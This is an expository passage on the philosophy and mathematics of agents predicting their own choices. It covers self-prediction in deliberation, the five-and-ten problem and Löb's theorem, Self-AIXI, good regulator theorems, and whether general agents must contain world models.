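Suppose Dana values act A at 10 and act B at 9, so she will do A if nobody interferes. To measure how likely she thinks she is to do B, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs C and pays S if she does B, for a net gain, S − C, of 3. If she buys the bet, doing B is worth 9 + 3 = 12 to her, which is more than A, so she buys it and does B. Because the bet changes her choice, her buying it doesn't show how likely she thought she was to do B before the offer.

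| Price | Prize | Betting rate | Net gain | Value of B with the bet | What Dana does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.90 | refuses and does A |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | accepts and does B |
| 97 | 100 | 0.97 | 3 | 12 | accepts and does B |

Dana agrees to pay 97 for a bet with a prize of 100, a rate of 0.97, but refuses to pay 0.10 for a bet with a prize of 1, a rate of 0.10. She accepts a bet only if the net gain is more than 1, the difference in value between A and B. If she were betting on her belief that she would do B, she would have accepted both, because anyone confident enough to bet at 0.97 should be glad to bet at 0.10. The bookmaker has therefore learned about her preferences, but not how likely she thought she was to do B.

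Levi's version uses bets on A, the act Dana prefers. She can profit from any bet on A that costs less than it pays by buying it and then doing A. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1. If that is also her probability, she is certain that she will do A. Levi holds that an option is open to an agent only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so B would no longer be open to Dana. With only one option left, there would be nothing for principles of rational choice to rule out.

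### What the critics deny

Rabinowicz argues that betting rates fail to measure probabilities when the offer of a bet changes the probability of the event. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that a sensible bettor relies on her belief about what would happen if she bet, which can differ from her belief about what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures.

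In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the same premise. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. He also rejects Levi's assumption that a rational agent must be certain she will choose rationally. Even an agent who is certain of this can be unsure what she will do until she works out which option is rational. Hájek thinks people often assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. Someone choosing between two universities may become more likely to accept one offer when the dean adds 10,000 dollars to the salary, and can recognise this before she has decided.

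Hájek also disputes Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no use. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, an agent deliberates by repeatedly revising them. If Dana starts with a probability of 0.5 for each act, her prospects are worth 9.5 on average. A is worth more than that, so she raises its probability, recalculates the average, and repeats this until A is almost certain. In her case, the probabilities affect only how long this takes, because A is better whatever she expects to do. They can affect the result in a game against an opponent who knows her habits, because what she is likely to do then affects how the opponent will play.

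Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, accept the betting argument within Frank Ramsey's theory, which defines a probability by the bets an agent would choose, but they deny that "probability" can only mean this. If a man has a phone that forecasts his choices, and we count the man and the phone as one agent, that agent has probabilities for its own acts even while the man is deliberating. Liu and Price therefore think that much of the dispute is about words.

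Liu and Price also reply, in a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), to Hájek's complaint that an agent's probabilities would have to vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she finishes. They compare her to Miss Marple, who was 75 percent sure before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is pacing the garden, thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is 75 percent sure would mislead his superior, but he has no better figure to give.

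They also have a reason for the thesis that doesn't depend on bets. When someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look at the weather rather than examine my own mind. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that we answer questions about our own choices in a similar way. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order it. The guest would normally answer the second question by deciding whether to have toast. He could instead predict his order from what he has had at past breakfasts, but then he would be treating himself as someone whose choice he was only observing.

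James Joyce, a decision theorist whom Levi counted among his opponents, believes that agents can assign probabilities to their present acts. But he also thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". The two sides therefore agree that an agent's prediction of its present choice is not a reason to make that choice.

### Expressing an intention

Anscombe distinguished a statement of intention from a statement of expectation by whether the speaker would support it with reasons for acting or with evidence. She added that someone who says "I am going to take a walk" normally knows what she will do without studying her own behaviour.

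In another of Anscombe's examples, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. With this one sentence, the doctor informs the patient, gives the nurse an order, and may express his decision. If the nurse takes the patient somewhere else, the doctor's statement is false, but the mistake lies in what the nurse did, not in how the doctor judged the evidence.

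In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the philosopher David Velleman argued that an intention is a kind of prediction, which the agent expects to come true because she makes it. He thought that people want to understand what they are doing. Once an agent expects to take a walk, staying at home would puzzle her, so the expectation gives her a motive to go. She could instead have expected to stay at home, and that would have come true too. Velleman called this "epistemic freedom", because the evidence she has beforehand doesn't determine which prediction she must make.

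The main objection is that beliefs should follow evidence. Before the woman expects to take a walk, she may have no more evidence that she will go than that she will stay. The philosopher Rae Langton compared forming a belief in this way to faith. Velleman can reply that she gains the evidence by forming the belief, because once she expects to go, she knows that this expectation will move her to do so. This may justify the belief once she has it, but it does not explain why she forms that belief rather than the opposite one, which would have been just as accurate.

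Velleman argues that an agent does what makes most sense to her given her desires and habits. Her desires then help determine what she predicts she will do, as goals do in active inference. But the action that makes most sense given her past is not always the one she has most reason to take. For example, a woman who has smoked for twenty years can easily make sense of smoking another cigarette, even if she has excellent reasons to refuse it.

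### Expecting to do what one has reason to do

In her April draft *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that philosophers have focused too much on people who expect to let themselves down. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has good reason to write. She begins instead with "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. For example, a woman may be certain that she will marry her partner, on much the same grounds as her best friend is certain of it, and still have to decide to marry.

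Hieronymi separates the question of whether I will lose a match from the question of whether to lose it. Evidence about the players bears on the first question, and reasons for or against losing bear on the second. She argues that answering one does not answer the other, and gives the example of neuroscientists who put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her they will use it to make her take a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and predicts that she will walk, but her prediction does not make her walk. For her to walk intentionally, the chip has to make her decide to walk, and she will make that decision for reasons in favour of walking.

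Hieronymi argues that it can be reasonable to deliberate about something one regards as certain, and that those who think otherwise confuse certainty with lack of control. A patient with a 30 percent chance of a genetic illness that nothing can prevent is uncertain, but has no decision to make about whether to prevent it. The woman's marriage, by contrast, depends on her decision, and she is certain of it partly because she is certain how she will decide.

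Hieronymi's opponents can say that such a person has already decided, so she gives a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. A friend who knows a man well tells him that he will adopt a child. He believes her, although he does not yet see the reasons as she expects him to. As he gradually comes to see them that way, he trusts her forecast more, and he can decide without setting it aside.

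If Hieronymi is right about this case, the weak thesis is false, because the man is certain of one option while he is still deliberating. The case does not conflict with Joyce's point, since the friend's forecast does not make adopting the child a good idea. Hieronymi does give examples in which a forecast is a reason, such as someone who becomes a whistle-blower partly because she trusts her resolve to hold. But she is forecasting her later choices, which Levi allows.

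On this account, Procrastinate's problem is that his forecast of what he will do conflicts with what he thinks he should do. He might make a side bet to give himself a stronger incentive to finish the review, or he might decline the review so that the editor can find someone else. Either way, he treats his own future choice as a fact to plan around, which shows that he can't rely on himself.

Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), also accepts that people may use such forecasts in deliberating, but only within limits. Hieronymi discusses two of his examples. Pierre knows a friend's embarrassing secret and expects to reveal it sooner or later. In one version, he reveals it now to impress a popular crowd, since he won't keep it anyway. In the other, he reveals it now to avoid revealing it later, when it would hurt his friend more. The forecast is the same in both,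 but only the first Pierre uses his own weakness as an excuse to gain something he should have given up.

### The five-and-ten problem

Predicting its own choice can cause worse trouble for a program that reasons about its own code. Suppose a program must take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note, and keeps whichever it takes. It knows the rules and its own code. It spends a fixed but very long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars", with x greater than y. It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof, and the 10 otherwise.

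This looks foolproof, but the program takes the 5. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. So if the program doesn't take the 10, it is true that "if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars". Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the program to find.
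2. The program finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes the 5.
3. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S has such a proof, S is true.

These steps use only the rules and the code, so the program's own logic can carry them out. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. A version of his theorem covers proofs of limited length. So if the search is long enough, the program finds a proof of S and takes the 5.

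Everything the program has proved is true, but it mistakenly bases its choice on a statement that is true only because of that choice. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes that rational choice should exclude such circular reasoning. AIXI avoids it because it never tries to prove what its own actions will be. But unlike a program running on a real computer, AIXI is not part of the world it models.

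One repair is to add a rule that researchers in agent foundations call "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing the notes, the program looks for a proof that it will not take a particular note, and if it finds one, it takes that note at once. If the program's logic proves only truths and the search for this kind of proof is long enough, the new rule ensures that the program never finds a proof of S. The rules make it easy to prove "if I take the 10, I get 10 dollars". If S were provable too, it would follow that the program won't take the 10, since it can't get both 10 dollars and nothing. The new rule would then make it take the 10, so its logic would have proved something false.

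Under the rule, the program cannot prove in advance which note it will leave, so something like Levi's weak thesis holds for it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) defends the related claim that it is not always possible to predict what free agents will do, even with full information and no randomness in how they decide.

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs faces a similar difficulty. If it is certain that it will take the 5, it gives taking the 10 a probability of zero, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that it takes the 10 divides by zero. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they can be defined even when the action has probability zero. This avoids the division by zero but does not determine what the probabilities should be.

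Designers can instead make the agent act at random once in a hundred times, so that it sometimes takes the 10 and learns what happens. This works with banknotes, but it can mislead an agent whose surroundings respond to the randomness. Suppose a guard blocks a bridge whenever he sees someone wandering aimlessly. An agent that has only ever approached the bridge at random will conclude that it can't cross, although the guard would have let it through if it had approached with a purpose.

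The agent could also treat its action as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues recommend. This gives the right answer in the banknote case. It is less clear what the agent should hold fixed when a copy of its program is making the same choice elsewhere. If the agent supposes that its own output changes and the copy's does not, it is supposing that the same code gives two different results. Researchers have not agreed on a general way to handle such cases.

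### Agents that learn to predict themselves

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, described Self-AIXI, an agent that uses self-prediction to make better choices. It predicts the world as AIXI does, but it also has a model of its own behaviour. This model is a mixture of many possible policies, weighted by how well each one has predicted the agent's past actions. For each action available now, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward if it takes that action and afterwards behaves as the model predicts, whereas AIXI works out the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest estimate.

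We can see how this works with the two doors from the discussion of decision transformers, where the right-hand door succeeds half the time and the left-hand door leads to a fork with one good path and one bad one. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that it always takes the better path at a fork, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that it does so only one time in ten. Its chance of success through the left-hand door is then

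0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

so it goes right. Later, it meets a fork somewhere else and takes the better path, because that has the higher estimate. The observation raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. The next time it faces the two doors, it expects to succeed on the left with a probability of about 0.57, so it goes left.

The agent chooses better actions than it predicted it would, and then learns to predict those better choices. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because an agent that never met another fork might keep underestimating itself and never try the left-hand door. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI is an ideal that no computer could run exactly, but the game-playing program AlphaZero worked on a similar principle. It trained a neural network to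 predict the moves its own search would choose, then used the network to guide later searches.

Self-AIXI uses forecasts of its later actions, but it chooses its present action by comparing rewards rather than by forecasting that action, so its method is compatible with Levi's thesis. A decision transformer, by contrast, gets its present action directly from a forecast.

In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, again including Hutter, extended self-prediction to agents that interact with each other. Their agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict, so they can learn about other agents that run similar programs. Suppose two such agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If each agent expects the other to make the same choice with a probability of 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is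 worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so both cooperate.

An agent that treats its choice as an intervention would defect, because defecting earns it 1 more whatever the other player does. A better self-model does not settle which agent is reasoning correctly, because that depends on the older dispute about whether to count what an act is evidence for or only what it causes.

### Planning one part at a time

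In the same discussion of December 2025, a reader replied along these lines to Yudkowsky's claim that prediction and planning are distinct kinds of cognitive work. The reader accepted the claim for an agent with a handful of hypotheses and possible actions, but argued that a blogger can't compare every post she might write. Even thirty yes-or-no choices would give her more than a billion possible posts. She has to think about parts of the post, such as whether to aim it at readers like Alice or Bob, whether to include a certain idea, and which joke to open with.

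These choices depend on each other. When the blogger considers which readers to write for, she needs to predict whether the post will include the idea. When she considers whether to include it, she has to stop predicting and decide. Suppose the post would have these values:

| | With the idea | Without the idea |
|---|---|---|
| For readers like Alice | 10 | 2 |
| For readers like Bob | 3 | 7 |

If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she will include the idea, writing for Alice has an expected value of 4.4 and writing for Bob has an expected value of 5.8. She chooses Bob, and then leaves the idea out because Bob wouldn't like it. The post is worth 7, although she could have written one worth 10. If she had started with a probability of 60 percent, she would have chosen Alice and included the idea. In both cases, her forecast about the idea helped determine the whole plan, and her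 final choice made the forecast look sensible.

With only two choices, she could avoid the mistake by comparing all four posts. With thirty, she can go back over earlier choices and try changing several at once, but she can't be sure she has found the best combination. The reader suspected that any intelligent agent would face this difficulty, because the more capable an agent is, the harder it is for the agent to predict itself.

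The same difficulty arises when an agent decides what to work on first. A programmer should redesign a project's foundations now if she will build an ambitious version, but improve the existing prototype if she will build a modest one. She has to start before she knows which version she will build, and what she learns from the early work may change her mind.

This reply only partly weakens Yudkowsky's claim. At any moment, the blogger is either deciding whether to include the idea or predicting whether she will, and decisions and predictions are still judged by different standards. But a designer can't permanently assign some questions to a predictor and others to a planner, because the same question has to move back and forth between them as the plan develops.

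## How accurate a model the pursuit of goals requires

The blogger has to forecast parts of her own plan, but a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting anything. Some agents may therefore be able to pursue goals without a world-model, and others may need only a rough one.

### Robots without maps

In the 1980s, a typical research robot built an internal map from its sensor readings, planned a route on the map and then moved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this was the wrong approach. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several simple processes in parallel, each connecting sensing directly to movement. In one robot, the most basic process steered away from nearby obstacles, another picked a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third looked for distant places and headed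 towards them.

Herbert, a robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drink cans. Its arm started to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between the fingers. Herbert had no plan that linked these steps. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again doesn't need to remember or predict what it would see.

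Brooks objected to the assumption that a machine needs an objective model of the world, with a separate entry for every object, and must identify and track those objects over time. Critics took him to be against internal representation of any kind, and the later retrospective *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his complaint about this reading.

Brooks's robots show that an agent can do useful work without forecasting. But each robot had only one job, which it did using reflexes its designers had worked out in advance. Herbert, for example, collected cans and could not be asked to fetch a book instead.

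### The good regulator theorem

Two cyberneticists had already claimed to prove that models are unavoidable. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that the brain, if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. Their theorem concerns a regulator that responds to each event s in a system with an action r. The event and the action together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, which means that the outcomes are as predictable as they can be. They prove that the simplest regulator of this kind follows a fixed rule,

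r = h(s)

and they call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events passed through the mapping h.

To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in a way that leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes in a way that leads to z₂. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to whichever of the two is already more common overall, so it isn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can keep one of them and drop the rest.

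The theorem shows only that a regulator doesn't need to act at random, which is much less than the paper's title suggests. The regulator can follow a fixed rule, and that rule may even ignore the system. Suppose frost kills a gardener's seedlings one year in ten, whatever she does. If she waters them, they survive in the other nine years, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits. If she never waters them, they always die, and the entropy is zero. "Never water" is therefore an optimal rule by this measure, and it counts as a model of the weather even though it doesn't depend on the weather.

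Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. The AI researcher John Wentworth, quoted in the online essay *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, thinks the title of their paper may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. People still believe the title, however. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem bears on machine consciousness but accepts without question that regulators need internal models, and says that even a thermostat contains one.

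Conant and Ashby's example of a cow supports their conclusion better than the theorem does. One centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When icy air hits the cow, nerves in the skin detect it and the body starts producing more heat before the blood cools. A regulator that responds only to errors can never prevent all of them, so acting on their causes has an advantage. However, the cow's response to icy air could be a fixed, evolved reflex that involves no forecasting by the cow.

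Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every regulator but uses a weaker idea of what a model is. An observer decides which situations count as good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, and off only when it is between 21 and 25. The observer can interpret "on" as a belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, and this belief will change appropriately as the thermostat switches. A different observer might attribute different beliefs to the thermostat.

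The model may also be trivial. A device that does nothing, in a room that stays comfortable by itself, "believes" only that the room is comfortable. Virgo and colleagues use such trivial models to explain robots that seem to work without models. But if a device that does nothing can count as having a model, the theorem can't show that regulators have to forecast.

In 2021 Wentworth proposed another repair, in which an agent has to store what it has learned about a system before it finds out which of many tasks it will face. If every difference in the evidence would matter for at least one task, the agent's memory must hold everything the evidence reveals about the system. Herbert, with only one task, didn't need to store this much.

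### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result for agents that can achieve many goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent always sees which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ given s, a). A world-model is an estimate of these probabilities.

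The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions by a fixed rule. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, whose length is the goal's depth, or a choice between several such sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to judge which option is more likely to succeed.

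For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) × p, where p is the best possible agent's probability of achieving that goal and δ is the agent's failure rate.

An observer can measure the probabilities by using goals with two alternatives. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it, and the observer wants to learn this from the robot's behaviour. The observer asks the robot to push the door ten times, with the goal that it opens either at most r times or more than r times. Before it starts, the robot must press one of two buttons to show which alternative it is aiming for. The observer repeats this with different values of r.

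| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than r |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most r |

A perfect robot changes its choice between r = 6 and r = 7 only if the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so an observer who sees this change learns roughly how the door behaves without touching it. With 100 pushes and a change of choice between 69 and 70, the range would narrow to between 0.694 and 0.704. An imperfect robot's choices give the observer less information. For example, a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose either alternative when r is 6 or 7.

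Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate every transition probability P in this way with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the model's error is about 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.11 at depth 50. The bound shrinks slowly as goals get deeper, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take a depth of more than 5,500. But for any failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth increases. An agent that often fails at very long tasks, but never does much worse than the best possible agent, must still have learned a good model.

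The bound is least helpful for rare events. At depth 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, it allows an error of 0.021 for a transition with probability 0.01. The agent could therefore meet the standard even if its model gave a one-in-a-hundred accident zero probability.

The method works only because the observer chooses the agent's goal, since behaviour alone would not separate beliefs from desires. It also relies on the agent's success, which is why the estimate measures the world itself. Savage's theorem, by contrast, can assign beliefs to an agent even when those beliefs are false.

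### Short goals and imperfect agents

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices can't be used to work out limits on any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. Given two buttons, it would press the same one whether they worked 60 and 30 percent of the time or 2 and 1 percent. This fits Brooks's robots, whose processes mostly reacted to whatever was in front of them.

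The researchers also tested a version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on a record of random behaviour and made agents more capable by giving them longer records. As agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the bound. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked as long as the agent did well on average.

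An environment of this size has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and each needs its own series of goals. Nobody could test an agent's knowledge of the real world this thoroughly. Richens and colleagues hope that more scalable methods will let people extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. Such methods would help designs like the Scientist AI, which need an accurate predictor, because training capable agents may be easier than building a predictor directly.

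They also argue that if a capable agent must contain an accurate model, training that agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to a general agent, meaning no training method that avoids learning a model.

This conclusion depends on what it means to contain a model. The theorem shows that the agent's policy holds the information, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. Suppose a navigation device stores only the best first turn for every pair of addresses in a city. With enough queries, someone could reconstruct much of the road map from its answers, although the device has no map and never predicts a journey. So Brooks could be right that a machine can act well without consulting a model, if somebody or something has already worked out what it should do for every goal.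 For a machine with many goals, it is usually far more efficient to keep the model and work out the answers as needed.

### New surroundings

In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved a similar result for agents that face changes in their surroundings rather than in their goals. If an agent keeps performing well under a wide enough range of changes, it must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what as well as which events tend to occur together.

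Suppose a boiler's gauge always matches its pressure. A model in which the pressure moves the gauge and one in which the gauge sets the pressure predict the same readings. An agent could achieve any goal with either model as long as the boiler keeps working as before. If somebody then jams the gauge at "low", an agent with the correct model ignores the reading, while an agent with the other model expects the pressure to fall and may turn up the heat. An agent that would handle this and enough other changes well must know that the pressure moves the gauge and not the reverse.

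Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent may achieve every goal it is tested on in one factory and still not know enough to work safely in another.

### Extensions of the theorem

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For random policies, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing.

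He also shows that an observer can use much simpler goals. The observer can have the agent choose between two runs, such as a door opening three times in a row or failing to open five times in a row, instead of asking about every way the door could open at most seven times in ten. If the door opens with probability p, the agent compares p³ with (1 − p)⁵. The observer can narrow down p by varying the lengths of the runs. As the goals get deeper, the error shrinks faster than in the original proof.

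The theorem holds even if the agent can't see anything. The goals have no deadline, so a blind agent can wander at random and will eventually reach every state as many times as it needs to. At the start, it must still judge correctly which alternative to aim for, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long could make the result false.

The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes. An agent that always receives the same observation can learn nothing about the states behind it, yet it can be optimal for every such goal. Goals in active inference usually concern observations, so an active predictor can be very good at getting the observations it prefers without knowing what the world behind them is like.

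Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the theorem's standard. They prove that if an agent follows a fixed, non-optimal rule based only on the current state, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a deep enough goal at which it does worse. A small weakness grows when a task repeats it. For example, an agent that is 99 percent as good as possible at one step is only about 0.004 percent as good as possible at a task that needs that step 1,000 times. So the observer can't keep improving the estimate just by making the goals deeper.

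Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, with goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent has a failure rate below one half on these goals, the error in the estimate is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives a much tighter bound than the original theorem.

| Goal depth | Bound from Richens and colleagues | Bound from Lu and colleagues |
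|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

However, the second part of the new bound doesn't shrink with depth, so here the bound never falls below about 0.03. The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input, because it checks whether that value lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. It can therefore test an agent in a known environment, such as a simulator, but can't discover how an unknown environment works.

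Lu and colleagues point out that success often depends on a few critical steps. An agent that shops online has to log in, choose the right version of a product and submit the order. It can be wrong about most other pages on the site and still complete the purchase.

### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

If only some parts of a model affect success, a designer could train the model to be accurate in those parts and ignore the rest. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) similarly describes a model as made for a purpose and needing to capture only the properties relevant to that purpose.

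A more accurate model can lead to a worse decision than a less accurate one. Suppose two options have true values of 10 and 9. One model predicts 9.4 and 9.6, and another predicts 20 and 5. The first model's errors are smaller, but an agent that chooses the option with the higher predicted value would choose the worse option using the first model and the better option using the second.

| Predictions | Average error | Option chosen | Loss | Options accepted if only payoffs above 12 will do |
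|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 and 9.6 | 0.6 | the one that pays 9 | 1 | neither, which is right |
| 20 and 5 | 7 | the one that pays 10 | 0 | the one that pays 10, which is wrong |

The model that predicts 20 and 5 has the larger errors, but an agent using it chooses correctly because the model puts the options in the right order. If the goal changes to accepting only payoffs above 12, the agent should reject both options. It would do so using the model with the smaller errors, but using the other model it would accept the option predicted to pay 20.

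Decision-focused learning trains a model on the loss from its decisions instead of the error in its predictions. This is harder than it sounds. If the model predicts 9.4 and 9.6, a slight change in either number leaves the decision and the loss unchanged, so the training program gets no indication of which way to adjust them. In 2017 Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed a substitute that changes gradually. For these two options, it is the larger of zero and

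1 − 2 × (predicted payoff of the better option − predicted payoff of the other)

where the 1 is the true difference between them. Predictions of 9.4 and 9.6 score 1.4. The score falls steadily as the better option gains ground, and reaches zero when its predicted lead is 0.5. Predictions of 20 and 5 also score zero, so training would leave those large errors alone.

Elmachtoub and colleagues found in 2023 that the best method depends on whether the family of models includes the true one. If it does and there are plenty of data, it is better to fit the data accurately and then optimise. If every available model is too simple, it is better to train the model for the decision, because this can put the unavoidable errors where they do least harm. Models of the real world are nearly always too simple, which favours this second method, called decision-focused learning, when the decision will stay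 the same.

### Models that predict only value

DeepMind's 2019 game-playing program MuZero applied a similar idea to long sequences of actions. Its predecessor AlphaZero had been given the rules of chess, Go and shogi, but MuZero had to learn its own model. It learned to predict the rewards, the value of the position and the moves that its own search would favour, rather than the board itself. It played the three board games about as well as AlphaZero and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

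In 2020 Christopher Grimm and his colleagues gave a theory of such models, based on what they called value equivalence. To evaluate an action, an agent needs the average value of the states it might lead to,

Σ P(s′ given s, a) × v(s′)

where v(s′) is the value of a state for the agent's goal. Leaving aside differences in predicted reward, two models are value-equivalent if they give the same average for every action and every value function in a chosen set.

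Suppose a door leads to one of three rooms, worth 0, 5 and 10. In reality it leads to the first or the last with equal probability, for an average value of 5. A model in which the door always leads to the middle room also gives 5, so it is accurate enough for this goal. But under a second goal, in which the last room is worth 20, the true average is 10 while the model still gives 5. Only the true probabilities give the right average for both goals, so a model that serves both must be exactly right about the door.

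Grimm and his colleagues showed in general that adding policies and value functions leaves fewer equivalent models. This result agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, though it approaches the question from the opposite direction. An agent with one fixed goal can do well with a badly distorted model, but each new goal rules out some distortions.

In 2023 Jinke He and colleagues reported that MuZero's model was unreliable for ways of playing unlike those in its training data. MuZero avoided much of this error by searching mainly among moves it already favoured, where the model was more accurate, but this also limited how much it could improve by planning.

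Claas Voelcker and colleagues showed in 2025 that the usual way of training such models doesn't always produce the correct one when outcomes are random. The door illustrates one reason. Suppose training compares the value of a randomly predicted room with the value of the room the agent actually entered. The true model predicts the wrong one of two very different rooms half the time, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts the middle room has an average squared error of only 25, so training favours it, although the agent never enters that room. An agent that needs at least 8 to pay a debt would then refuse the door, even though going through it gives an even chance of getting enough.

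### The opposite mistake

In model-based reinforcement learning, engineers usually train a model to predict the next state and then use it to choose actions that earn reward. In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next state was often a poor guide to how well the agent performed. They called this problem with training for accuracy "objective mismatch." They could also alter a model so that the agent did much worse while the model's measured accuracy hardly changed.

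A model with a low average error on its training data can still lead an agent to choose badly. The average gives most weight to common situations, whereas success may depend on a few rare ones. Planning also tends to select options that the model overrates. Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.5 too high, and comparing more plans increases this expected error.

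Another remedy is to train the model to reconstruct what the agent observes as well as to predict reward. Danijar Hafner and his colleagues did this with Dreamer, an agent they described in *Nature* in 2025. With the same settings, Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks, and it collected diamonds in the game Minecraft without examples from human players. When the researchers stopped one of the two training signals from shaping the model's internal representation, they found that Dreamer relied mainly on reconstruction. Rewards are often rare, but every observation gives a model something to learn from. Training for accuracy can therefore help even when much of what the model learns won't affect a decision.

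### Keeping goals out of forecasts

In March 2026, a short essay on an online forum argued that a mind works better if it keeps its goals out of its forecasts. It recommends imagining possible futures with as little bias as possible, making only the choice that is due now, and leaving later ones to one's better-informed future self. The essay contrasts this with "clinging", in which people focus on futures that contain what they want and avoid thinking about the others. Clinging distorts their forecasts because the easiest way to avoid thinking about an unpleasant future is to treat it as unlikely.

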